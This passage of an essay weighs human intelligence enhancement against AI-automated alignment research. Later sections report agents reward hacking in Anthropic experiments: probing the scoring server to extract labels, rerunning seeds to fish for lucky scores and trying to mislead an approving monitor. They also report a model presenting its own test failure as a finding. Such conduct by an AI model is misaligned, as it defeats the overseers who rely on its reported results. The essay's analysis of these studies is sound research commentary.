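However, editors need to know which variants actually cause higher intelligence. Selection can use variants that are only near the causal ones, because children inherit DNA in long stretches, but changing one of these markers by itself would do nothing. Each successful edit would also add very little. If a typical edit added 0.2 points (an invented figure), 50 points would take 250 correct edits, and every cut risks damaging the cell. Researchers could instead edit stem cells and discard the failures, but they would then have to turn the good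 cells into healthy embryos, which raises the same problem of chemical marks. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly says multiplex editing "may be quite a few years away", even though his company has an interest in better reproductive technology.

The law is also stricter about editing than about selection. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited at a single gene, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. Since 2015 an annual US budget provision has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

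### Would very large gains be real?

Enthusiasts' estimates of the gain from the stronger methods range from about 2 to 6 standard deviations, or 30 to 90 IQ points. Benson-Tilsen bases his estimate on existing scores, which explain more than 12% of the variation in IQ and so have a correlation with it of at least a third. He therefore expects that raising the score by ten standard deviations would raise IQ by more than 3.3 standard deviations, or about 50 points. With the Nucleus correlation of 0.44, the same calculation gives 66 points.

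These are estimates of something nobody has observed. Among 8 billion people, the highest polygenic score would be a little over six standard deviations above average, so ten is beyond anyone alive. The calculation assumes that a straight line fitted to ordinary people continues that far, which it might not. If many variants help by easing the same limit, such as the brain's energy supply, most of the benefit may come from the first few dozen. But large gains from small genetic effects do happen. Breeders have pushed the growth of chickens many standard deviations beyond that of their ancestors, though these chickens often have weak legs and heart trouble.

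That points to a second worry, that genes affect several traits. Benson-Tilsen discusses a version of this called "Algernon's law": if evolution could easily have made a change that increases intelligence but didn't, the change probably harmed survival or reproduction in some way. He thinks people can get around this, partly because some of those harms matter less now. For example, a brain that burns more energy is no great problem for someone with plenty of food. Branwen also finds that variants linked to higher intelligence tend to go with less disease. This is good evidence about small gains in the normal range, but much weaker evidence about a child ten standard deviations above average.

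The geneticist in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* describes an analysis of British data that found a correlation of −0.59 between a variant's effect on its carrier's IQ and its association with the IQ of the carrier's relatives. Taken literally, this means many variants that raise a child's IQ would lower it when only a parent has them. The geneticist doesn't believe this and suspects hidden confounding. A method that maximizes a polygenic score would also amplify any errors in it, and repeated selection would do so in every round.

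Scores also predict less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the people in the original studies, who were mostly European. Porneso explains that correcting for ancestry helps only partly, and that a score can lose accuracy even within one population when circumstances change. As an extreme example, he says that a score for educational achievement based on women in the sixteenth century would predict nothing today. So an estimate of 50 points for one group of families could be much too high for another, and today's scores may be somewhat out of date by the time the children are adults.

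### Two timelines

Every method that acts before birth has the same generational lag. An exceptional teenager might contribute at 15, but 25 is a more typical age to start useful research, so the table below uses both. The dates are counted from December 2026 and allow a year from the decision to use a method to the first birth, plus an assumed 5 to 10 years of development for the strong method.

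| | Selection available now | A strong method |
|---|---|---|
| Method ready | 2026 | 2031 to 2036 |
| First births | 2027 | 2032 to 2037 |
| First children reach 15 | 2042 | 2047 to 2052 |
| First children reach 25 | 2052 | 2057 to 2062 |
| Average gain | About 1 to 7 IQ points | Perhaps 30 or more, if the method works |

The estimate of 5 to 10 years is optimistic. Researchers were already talking about growing eggs from ordinary body cells within 5 or 10 years when Branwen wrote about them, and in September 2026 Porneso still treated the number of embryos as a basic limit on selection. A technique also doesn't always arrive just because it seems possible. Branwen gives the example of human cloning, which many people expected soon after scientists cloned other mammals, but nobody is known to have cloned a human.

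The table covers only the first children, and a generation of researchers would take longer. Cautious doctors would want to see that a handful of children were healthy before producing thousands. If they waited until those children were eight, when cognitive tests are reasonably informative, the larger group would reach 25 between 2066 and 2071. More money or better laboratory tools could make a strong method ready sooner, but the children would still take about as long to grow up.

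## Can living adults be made more intelligent?

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. If a treatment arrived in 2032, a working alignment researcher could take it that year and return to the same project with the same knowledge and greater ability. No treatment available today comes close to this.

People can easily mistake other benefits for greater intelligence. Coffee may let a tired researcher work for two more hours, and a few weeks of practice may raise a score on a memory test. Both are real gains, but neither means the researcher will notice a flaw that colleagues missed, or have an idea they would never have had. Better ideas and judgement are the main reasons for wanting enhanced researchers, but are also the hardest to measure in a trial that lasts an afternoon.

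### Editing genes in the adult brain

Denecke and Korpan (2023), in *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible*, proposed changing hundreds or thousands of genetic variants in the brain cells of a living person. They estimated that between 10,000 and 24,000 variants affect intelligence, by about 0.2 IQ points each. The treatment would work roughly like this:

1. A laboratory packs two kinds of RNA into tiny bubbles of fat, like those in the Pfizer and Moderna COVID vaccines. One kind carries instructions for building an editing protein, and the other guides that protein to its targets.
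2. A doctor injects the bubbles into a vein.
3. A molecule on the surface of each bubble fits a receptor that normally lets cholesterol particles into the brain.
4. Brain cells absorb the bubbles and build the editor.
5. The editor finds its targets and changes a few letters of DNA. It avoids cutting both strands, which could destroy the chromosome.
6. The doctor repeats the process with another batch of perhaps 100 edits.

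Denecke and Korpan assumed that half the edits would succeed in a typical cell, and that a variant would have half the effect in an adult that it would have in an embryo. They also allowed for variants the editors can't change, variants too risky to change, and accidental damage. Multiplying these factors gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.21, so an adult would get about a fifth of the benefit of perfect edits in an embryo. With the genetic data available in 2023, perfect embryo edits would have added at most about 30 IQ points, so an adult would have gained at most about 6.

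They projected a much larger gain, of over 100 points, by assuming genetic data from 3 million people instead of 135,000, and 2,500 edits per person. The arithmetic is reasonable (2,500 × 0.2 × 0.21 = 105), but nobody could make that many edits. The most they found in a published experiment on human cells was 31 at once, in a type of cell that is unusually easy to edit. A student had made several thousand in one cell, but only by targeting a gene with several thousand copies. Thirty-one average edits would add about 1.3 IQ points (31 × 0.2 × 0.21).

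Delivery is another problem, because the brain has roughly 200 billion cells and the liver traps most bubbles of this kind before they can get there. Denecke and Korpan cite an experiment that got particles into the brain, but it delivered cancer drugs to glial cells, which support neurons, so reaching neurons might need a different surface molecule. Viruses enter cells more easily, but the immune system learns to destroy them after the first dose, which is a serious drawback for a treatment that needs many doses. Cells would also end up with different sets of edits. Denecke and Korpan point out that the average neuron has about 1,500 random mutations by age 45 and usually still works, though they concede that edits would fall in important stretches of DNA more often than random mutations do.

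Better delivery may come anyway, because companies want to treat brain diseases such as Huntington's. But even perfect delivery might not raise intelligence much. Geneticists estimate a variant's effect by comparing people who have carried it since conception with people who don't carry it, and some variants act by shaping brain development. The activity of DCX, a gene involved in the movement of young neurons, falls about 80-fold between the second trimester of pregnancy and the age of 27. Changing how the gene works in a 35-year-old would probably do very little.

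Denecke and Korpan reply that about 84% of genes are active somewhere in the adult brain, and that genes involved in the connections between neurons stay active throughout adulthood. This is some evidence that editing them in adults would have an effect, but a gene can have most of its effect while the brain is wiring itself and then only maintain the result. They also cite adult gene therapy for sickle cell disease, but that works because the body constantly makes new blood cells from edited stem cells, whereas adults keep most of their neurons for life. So the assumption that edits would have half their usual effect is a guess. If the true figure were a tenth, the projected gain of 105 points would fall to 21, even with all 2,500 edits.

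In mid-2026, one of the two co-authors, posting online as "kman", called the 2023 proposal "very overly optimistic" and doubted that it could work without big breakthroughs in editing and delivery. Kman still wanted a huge project to attempt those breakthroughs, but didn't think a small one could make progress, and thought changes made before birth would be a lot easier.

### Stimulant drugs

Many healthy people take prescription stimulants hoping to think better. The usual ones are methylphenidate (Ritalin) and amphetamine, which doctors prescribe for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and modafinil, which they prescribe for narcolepsy.

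Stimulants are most useful to people who are tired. In *Acute caffeine supplementation as a nutrition-based strategy*, a 2026 meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier trials), caffeine improved vigilance by 0.73 standard deviations in sleep-deprived people. The effects in rested people are much smaller. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 studies of single doses in healthy adults who weren't sleep-deprived. Modafinil improved performance by 0.12 standard deviations and methylphenidate by 0.21, while amphetamine had no detectable effect. On an IQ scale, 0.21 standard deviations would be about 3 points, but methylphenidate mainly improved recall, sustained attention and impulse control. An earlier meta-analysis that Roberts and colleagues cite found no effect of stimulants on planning or decision-making.

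Brain scans suggest this may be because stimulants make people more alert and persistent without making them more able. *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks* (Kay, Wheelock and colleagues, 2025) compared 337 children who had taken a stimulant on the morning of a scan with more than 5,000 who had not. The two groups differed in brain networks linked to wakefulness and reward, much as children who slept longer differed from those who slept less. A small trial of methylphenidate in five healthy adults showed the same pattern. Stimulants were associated with better test scores or school grades only in children who had ADHD or slept too little. The children were not randomly assigned to take stimulants, so the comparison of scores and grades is weaker evidence than the adult trial, but both fit this explanation.

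Few trials have tested reasoning directly. *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants* (Repantis, Bovy and colleagues, 2020) gave 48 men a placebo on one day and either methylphenidate, modafinil or caffeine on another. One test asked them to complete patterns of geometrical figures, much like the puzzles in an IQ test. None of the drugs significantly improved the results. The average score was 74% on methylphenidate and 68% on placebo. With only 16 men taking each drug, that difference could easily be chance, but the trial was also too small to rule out a modest benefit. Methylphenidate did reduce fatigue and helped the men remember more words the next day.

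Chess is closer to research, since players have to find good plans among a vast number of possibilities. *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess* (Franke, Gränsmark and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial in which 39 male players each took modafinil, methylphenidate, caffeine and a placebo on different days. Each day they played twenty 15-minute games against a program adjusted to their strength. All three drugs made them think for longer, so they lost more games on time. Over all 3,059 games, the drugs gave no benefit. When Franke and colleagues left out the 183 games lost on time, players scored better on modafinil and methylphenidate than on placebo. In an ECNP press release, *Cognitive enhancing drugs can improve chess play* (2017), the trial's leader compared the gain to having the white pieces in every game, which is worth about 5%.

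Leaving out games lost on time is a problem, because the drugs helped cause those losses. Suppose players win 50 games in every 100 with or without a drug, but lose 8 on time with it and only 4 without it. Excluding those losses gives a win rate of 50/92, or 54%, with the drug and 50/96, or 52%, without it, although the drug hasn't helped anyone win. Some of the reported gain could have arisen this way. Franke and colleagues also found a benefit when they adjusted for the length of games, so the gain may not all be an artefact.

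Even a real gain in chess might not carry over to research. Mihailov and Savulescu (2018), in *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement*, argue that the drugs probably just stopped amateurs from moving too hastily, a habit chess teachers already train beginners to avoid. Researchers who need more time to think can usually take it without a drug.

*Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) reported less encouraging results on a task that rewards systematic thought. In a knapsack problem, a person tries to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. Forty adults attempted eight such problems, twice each, on methylphenidate, amphetamine, modafinil and a placebo, in sessions at least a week apart. Neither they nor the experimenters knew which they had taken.

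People found the best answer about half the time, and the drugs didn't significantly change that. But the average value of their answers fell slightly on the drugs, even though they worked harder. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones with a placebo. They also moved items in and out more often but gained less from each move, apparently because their choices were more random.

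Bowman and colleagues also found that people whose moves were more productive than average on placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs. This would be bad news for alignment researchers, who are presumably above average at difficult problems. But the individual effects of methylphenidate and amphetamine went in opposite directions, which is odd for two drugs that act in similar ways. I would want the reversal replicated before relying on it.

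However, Battleday and Brem (2015), in *Modafinil for cognitive neuroenhancement in healthy non-sleep-deprived subjects*, reviewed earlier studies and concluded that modafinil improved attention, learning and planning-related abilities more consistently on complex tests than on basic ones. A few of the studies also reported worse creative thinking. Taken with the later trials, this makes modafinil a plausible aid to long, careful work, but not a substitute for greater ability. Mihailov and Savulescu also cite evidence that when people are short of sleep, naps preserve performance better than modafinil or amphetamine.

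### Stimulating the brain through the scalp

Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) passes a weak current between electrodes on the scalp. The current makes nearby neurons slightly more or less likely to fire, which researchers hope will help people learn from mental exercises. Many trials target the front of the brain, which supports working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information for a few seconds.

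*Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 23 randomised trials in healthy adults. Everyone did the same kind of training, but only some received real stimulation. The stimulated groups scored 0.42 standard deviations higher on the tasks they had practised. On other working-memory tasks the difference was only 0.13, which was not statistically significant. The gap between those two figures could also be chance, so the trials don't show that the benefit is limited to practised tasks. But they give little reason to expect a large improvement on other tasks, especially solving new problems, which is much less like the training than another memory test is.

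Better stimulation settings might produce larger effects, but the best ones are still unknown, according to Santander, Leslie and colleagues (2024) in *Towards optimized methodological parameters for maximizing the behavioral effects*. Stimulation may also have drawbacks. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes an experiment in which stimulating one brain area helped people learn number material but made them slower to use it automatically, while stimulating another area had the opposite effect.

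### Brain implants

Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, first put its device in a person in January 2024. The implant's roughly one thousand electrodes record from the part of the brain that controls movement. By early 2026 about twenty people had one, and people with paralysis were using it to control computers. Merge Labs, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, launched in January 2026 with about $250 million. It planned to communicate with neurons using molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes, but it started as a research laboratory and had no product for patients.

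Brain implants have helped paralysed people move a cursor, but improving someone's reasoning is a different problem. The person moving the cursor already knows where it should go. The implant picks up the brain's attempt to move, and software translates it into a command. Similarly, a cochlear implant restores hearing by sending signals into a system that can already process sound. To improve reasoning, engineers would have to work out which signals would lead someone to a better idea, and where to send them. In the *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen says the fundamental problem with connecting brains to computers is that nobody knows how to write code that transforms neural signals in a way that is useful for thinking.

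Faster output wouldn't help much either. A researcher who writes 1,000 words a day at 60 words a minute spends about 17 minutes typing, and an implant that doubled that speed would save about 8 minutes. An implant could also give faster access to an AI system, but then the AI would be doing the extra reasoning.

Benson-Tilsen is more interested in using electrodes to connect distant parts of the same brain, because the brain itself might learn to use the new links. About half the human brain consists of long-range wiring and its insulation, compared with about a tenth in rodents, which suggests that fast communication between regions matters for intelligence. But he thinks a major effect would probably require more than a million connections. Current implants provide fewer than 10,000 and tend to kill neurons where they enter. The number of electrodes would have to double every year for ten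 years to go from about a thousand to a million. Linking two people's brains might need a hundred times fewer connections, though it isn't clear how much this would help two researchers who can already talk to each other.

Other ideas are still speculative. Signalling molecules might not restore childlike learning if the brain has already lost the necessary long-range connections, and they could damage existing skills and memories. A transplant would need at least 100 million laboratory-grown neurons, and nobody yet knows how to grow neurons of the right quality or get enough of them to connect usefully.

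### Could any method help within ten years?

Drugs, brain stimulation and implants probably won't make living adults better at the difficult parts of alignment research. Stimulants can help a tired person stay alert, and perhaps help some people work more carefully, but the trials give no good reason to expect better ideas. There is even less evidence that stimulating the brain through the scalp would help. By 2036, implants will probably be much better for people with paralysis, but researchers probably still won't know how to make a healthy person reason better.

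Gene editing is the clearest route to a large gain, but it has too many steps left. Researchers would need to make hundreds of edits in cultured cells, then in the brains of mice, then in larger animals, before running a safety trial in patients and finally a trial in healthy volunteers. If each step took only two years and nothing failed, the last would finish around the end of 2036. Most would probably take longer, and regulators would have good reason to be cautious about permanent changes to healthy brains.

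One advantage of adult methods over changes made before birth is that people would soon know whether they worked. By a standard rule of thumb, a trial needs about 144 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a gain of 5 IQ points. A gain of 30 points would be obvious with about six people in each group, and researchers could measure it within months. Nobody has reported a gain close to that size in healthy adults.

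## How much alignment research can AI already do?

AI agents have done some alignment research with little human help. In two experiments in 2026, Anthropic gave them problems whose solutions a computer could score, and they outscored human researchers in both. However, the conditions of the comparisons favoured the agents, and models do much worse on research that people have to grade. AI can therefore do some parts of a project very quickly, but the speed of the whole project depends on the parts it can't yet do well.

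### Learning from a weaker teacher

The earlier experiment concerned weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker AI model labels the examples used to train a stronger one. This setup stands in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. If the stronger model simply copies the labels, it also learns the weaker model's mistakes. Ideally, it would treat the labels as hints about the intended task and rely on its own knowledge where they are unreliable.

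Wen and colleagues used a teacher model with 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a student with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Their measure of success was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

Here W is the weak teacher's accuracy, S is the student's accuracy after training on the teacher's labels, and C is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would with correct labels. As a made-up example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student could reach 80% with correct labels, a student that reaches 64.6% has a PGR of 4.6/20, or 0.23, and one that reaches 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97.

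Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, and their computing and model use cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that did not contain the correct labels. It came up with a method, trained a student and sent the student's predictions to a server, which returned a PGR. It could then share its findings and code with the other agents and try again, with no limit on attempts.

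One of their methods, which scored 0.75, uses the strong model's internal representations to find similar examples and checks whether the teacher gave them similar labels, since a label that differs from all its neighbours is probably a mistake. It then trains the student only on the half of the examples whose labels look most trustworthy. Wen and colleagues could still understand methods like this, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have.

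The human result was a modest baseline. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in about 112 hours compared with the agents' 800, and they were tuning existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. It is therefore unclear whether the agents were more skilled, but they were faster. They put in their 800 hours in five days, and two people would need ten working weeks to do the same.

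The agents benefited from a little human direction. They made much faster progress when each one was given a different starting point, such as reweighting the data or using tools for inspecting a model's internals. Without assigned starting points, they soon converged on a few ideas, mainly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions, and their PGR was almost three times the human result instead of more than four times. More detailed instructions made the results worse, because a fixed workflow led the agents to run full experiments before doing quick tests of whether an idea made sense.

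### Did the methods work elsewhere?

The best method transferred fairly well to other kinds of data. According to Anthropic, it had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human result. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on coding. It relied heavily on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code.

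When researchers used one of the agents' methods to train Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, the score rose by only half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the trial apparently didn't include the best one. They suspect that they asked the model for its preferences too crudely. The result shows that a PGR close to 1 on a small model doesn't guarantee a gain on a large one, though a single null result can't show that the agents' ideas never transfer.

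### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also engaged in reward hacking, which means raising a score by exploiting how it is measured instead of doing the intended task. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it told the student to choose that answer and ignore the teacher. On coding, where the task was to judge whether programs were correct, agents ran the programs and read off the results. They also learned to group programs by the AI model that wrote them and to work out which groups contained more correct ones.

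Some agents trained many students that differed only in their random starting numbers, kept the luckiest, and used it to train the next generation. Others extracted correct labels from the scoring server. For each of the five test examples they were least sure about, they changed only that answer and used the rise or fall in PGR to tell whether the new or old answer was right.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions prevented them only when the limit was very strict, at around ten across hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic disqualified the cheating entries it detected, and the main results come from the chat data, which was harder to game.

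Some of the tricks on mathematics and coding also worked on the harder problems the researchers had set aside to catch methods that don't generalise. The most common answer is often right on difficult problems too. So a method can pass a test on new problems without showing how to supervise a smarter model. Wen and colleagues recommend testing methods on entirely new datasets, which would catch more of these cases.

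### Fixing ten known failures

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents a more practical job. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to train small, openly available models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, usually one at a time:

1. Four agents surveyed the published research and wrote a shared summary.
2. Five others each proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results, so that they couldn't change their reasoning afterwards.
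3. A monitoring model read the code. It rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. Each agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the model. The agent posted the result where the others could see it and began again, for up to 48 hours.

For each benchmark, the score was the share of the safety gap that the method closed:

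share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed. Moving from 0.6 to 0.9, for example, closes 75% of the gap to 1. For each failure, they combined the scores from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would therefore score 0, although its ordinary average would be 60%. This made it harder to succeed with a trick that worked on only one benchmark. They also rejected methods that significantly worsened a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

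| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | States something it privately knows is false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group determine its output | 60% |
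| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

These figures come from the benchmarks on which the agents were trying to improve scores, so other tests matter more. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. In Petri, an automated audit that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the chosen methods reduced nearly all the failures. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had trained. The largest of those had only about 14 billion parameters. In a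 separate test, though, agents spent a week on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters and reduced all ten failures together.

These improvements are better evidence of useful work than the PGR result because they held up on several kinds of test. Part of the credit belongs to the people who assembled the benchmarks, because when agents worked against only one benchmark, their methods didn't generalise.

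### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers, with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

But the researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing any scores, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and learned from each result. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also overstates how good the winning method is. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error of about 3 points, the top one would score roughly 8 points too high. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, and add that researchers at leading laboratories might do better with more time and resources.

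On deception, the size of the agents' lead over humans depends on which results are compared. Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the gap and humans 20%. But the 85% averages the agents' final results over several runs, while the 20% averages six human proposals, good and bad. Anthropic says that Claude's best method performed only 20% better than the best human one. The human ideas were much weaker on some other failures, and for three of the seven failures, none improved the score without harming the model's abilities.

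Starting from a human idea also didn't help the agents. Thirty runs that began with a researcher's idea ended with about the same scores as thirty that didn't. This is a little surprising, since human direction had helped in the weak-to-strong experiment. Perhaps the ideas added little to the literature survey that all the agents had read. The agents were also free to abandon the ideas.

The agents mostly refined published ideas. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one known technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Chen and colleagues then ran two searches that accepted only ideas another model judged sufficiently novel. The resulting methods scored as well or better, but in the Petri audit the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. These results are weak evidence about whether agents could find an idea the field lacks, which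 is where enhanced researchers might help most.

A revised version has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). It drops the word "reliably" and describes the methods as "largely" preserving the models' other abilities. Both changes fit the evidence. Each of the ten failures already had a definition and a set of tests, so the agents did not have to discover the problems.

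### Could an AI align its successor?

Another test came closer to the labs' plan of using each generation of AI to align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, starting from an early version that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set closed 65% of the safety gap in a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

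The winning set contained about 2,400 examples. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal alignment procedure, but that figure overstates the gain. Sonnet 5 targeted ten specific failures in the same kind of audit that scored its work, whereas normal training has to cover much more. The early version had also already received some training on alignment-related data.

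The two models were close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on an index that combines many capability benchmarks. So the test shows that a model can help align a slightly stronger one against known failures, but not what would happen if the gap were much larger. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

Cheating was less of a problem in the August study than in the weak-to-strong experiment. A monitoring model checked 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent reran an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight the agent tried to mislead the model that approved its plans. Some attempts fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported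 result.

The researchers had also made cheating harder by requiring agents to submit a trained model instead of a list of predictions, so they couldn't extract answers by changing one prediction at a time. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. The monitor was another copy of Opus 4.8, and it worked partly because the agents tended to write down what they were doing. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the attempts, but warns that this might not hold for future models.

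### Research that people grade by hand

The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, which can't be scored automatically. In the first round, in October, Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Graders used the standards they would apply to an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65%.

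A score of 65% doesn't mean that a person can use two-thirds of the work and finish the rest. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a text budget, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. This is a serious mistake in judging results, because someone who read only the conclusion would be misled.

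Epoch repeated the test in November with six newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

In Epoch's October tests, the models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work that needed judgement. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. This pattern is useful even though Epoch's work isn't alignment research and an employee standard is demanding. Epoch had removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. Hong and colleagues expect more tasks to follow as models improve.

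### Why the successes had automatic scores

Both of Anthropic's experiments gave agents quick feedback on every attempt. This matters because making many attempts can compensate for an agent's poor judgement only when something else reliably sorts the good ideas from the bad. If only 1 in 100 of an agent's ideas is good, there is a 78% chance that 150 ideas will include at least one good one, and automatic scoring can find it with almost no effort. A person who needed two hours to judge each idea would spend 300 hours, or nearly eight working weeks, and might still choose the wrong one.

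Researchers also tend to choose problems with a clear score, because they need some way to tell whether the agents succeeded. Anthropic, for example, deliberately chose weak-to-strong supervision as a problem "unusually well-suited to automation". Agents therefore have few successes on vaguer problems partly because researchers have run few experiments on them. Epoch's tests fill some of this gap, and the models fell short in those tests.

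Many alignment research tasks have no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls these tasks "fuzzy", meaning that they lack clear criteria and that human judgement of them is systematically flawed. An example would be deciding whether an argument for a model's safety is sound.

Even weak-to-strong supervision becomes hard to score in the situation it is meant to represent, because calculating the PGR requires correct labels and people supervising a superintelligence would often not have them. Wen and colleagues hope that agents will find a method that works across many scorable problems, which people could then use to train AI to judge ones that are harder to score. The plan is reasonable but depends on methods transferring well, and the coding and Sonnet 4 results were mixed at best.

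An automatic score doesn't guarantee success either. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch test in which models had to invent a new training technique and match the improvement that human researchers had recently achieved with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of chip time, a strong existing method to improve on and no access to the researchers' paper.

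GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human improvement on a generous reading, but only 15% after the graders allowed for how much its method slowed training. Its gain also seemed to come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models that had apparently memorised the human paper still didn't match its result, so coming up with the idea wasn't the only difficulty.

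The different starting points may explain much of the contrast with Anthropic's results. The agents in the weak-to-strong experiment had to beat the results of a week of tuning by two people, while Epoch's had to match a successful new method. In the August study, each attempt also took only half an hour of training, so the agents could make many failed attempts.

### How much faster would a whole project go?

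Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the speed-up of a whole project when only part of it gets faster. If AI makes a fraction p of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In the earlier example, AI made experiments ten times faster. Experiments had taken 60% of the project's time, so the whole project went about 2.2 times faster. If better researchers also halved the time spent on the other 40%, the speed-up would be 1/(0.2 + 0.06), or about 3.8.

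| | Time for experiments | Time for everything else | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary researchers, no AI | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Better researchers, no AI | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| Ordinary researchers with AI | 0.06 | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| Better researchers with AI | 0.06 | 0.20 | 3.8 |

Without AI, the better researchers make the project only 25% faster. With AI, they make it about 77% faster, because the work that depends on them takes up 87% of the remaining time instead of 40%. AI that speeds up experiments therefore makes good human judgement more valuable, which is an argument for using both routes together if they are available at the same time. But if AI also halved the time needed for the work that depends on judgement, ordinary researchers would get the full 3.8-fold speedup.

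Checking the agents' work can also reduce the speed-up. Owen and Bye found that people had to verify everything the agents reported. If checking added a tenth of the original total time to the time for everything else, the speed-up with ordinary researchers would fall from 2.2 to about 1.8 (1/0.56).

Amdahl's law may be too pessimistic in another way, because it assumes that a project always needs the same mix of work. When experiments take less work, researchers can run more of them and spend less time deciding which are worthwhile. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, examined Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Suppose they used to spend half their time on code, and that every piece of research needs code and other work in a fixed proportion. If AI didn't speed up the other work, they could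 at most double their output by spending all their time on the other work, and they would have no use for more than twice as much code.

Since they produced eight times as much code, either the mix is flexible or much of the extra code is padding. Kwa assumes some flexibility and calculates the gain in research output as 8^0.5, or about 2.8. He lowers this to a central estimate of about 2.5 to allow for wordy or barely useful code. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

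For the project above, the same formula gives 10^0.6, or about 4, instead of 2.2. That is plausible when extra experiments can replace thought, as they did in Anthropic's studies, but less so when nobody knows which experiment to run.

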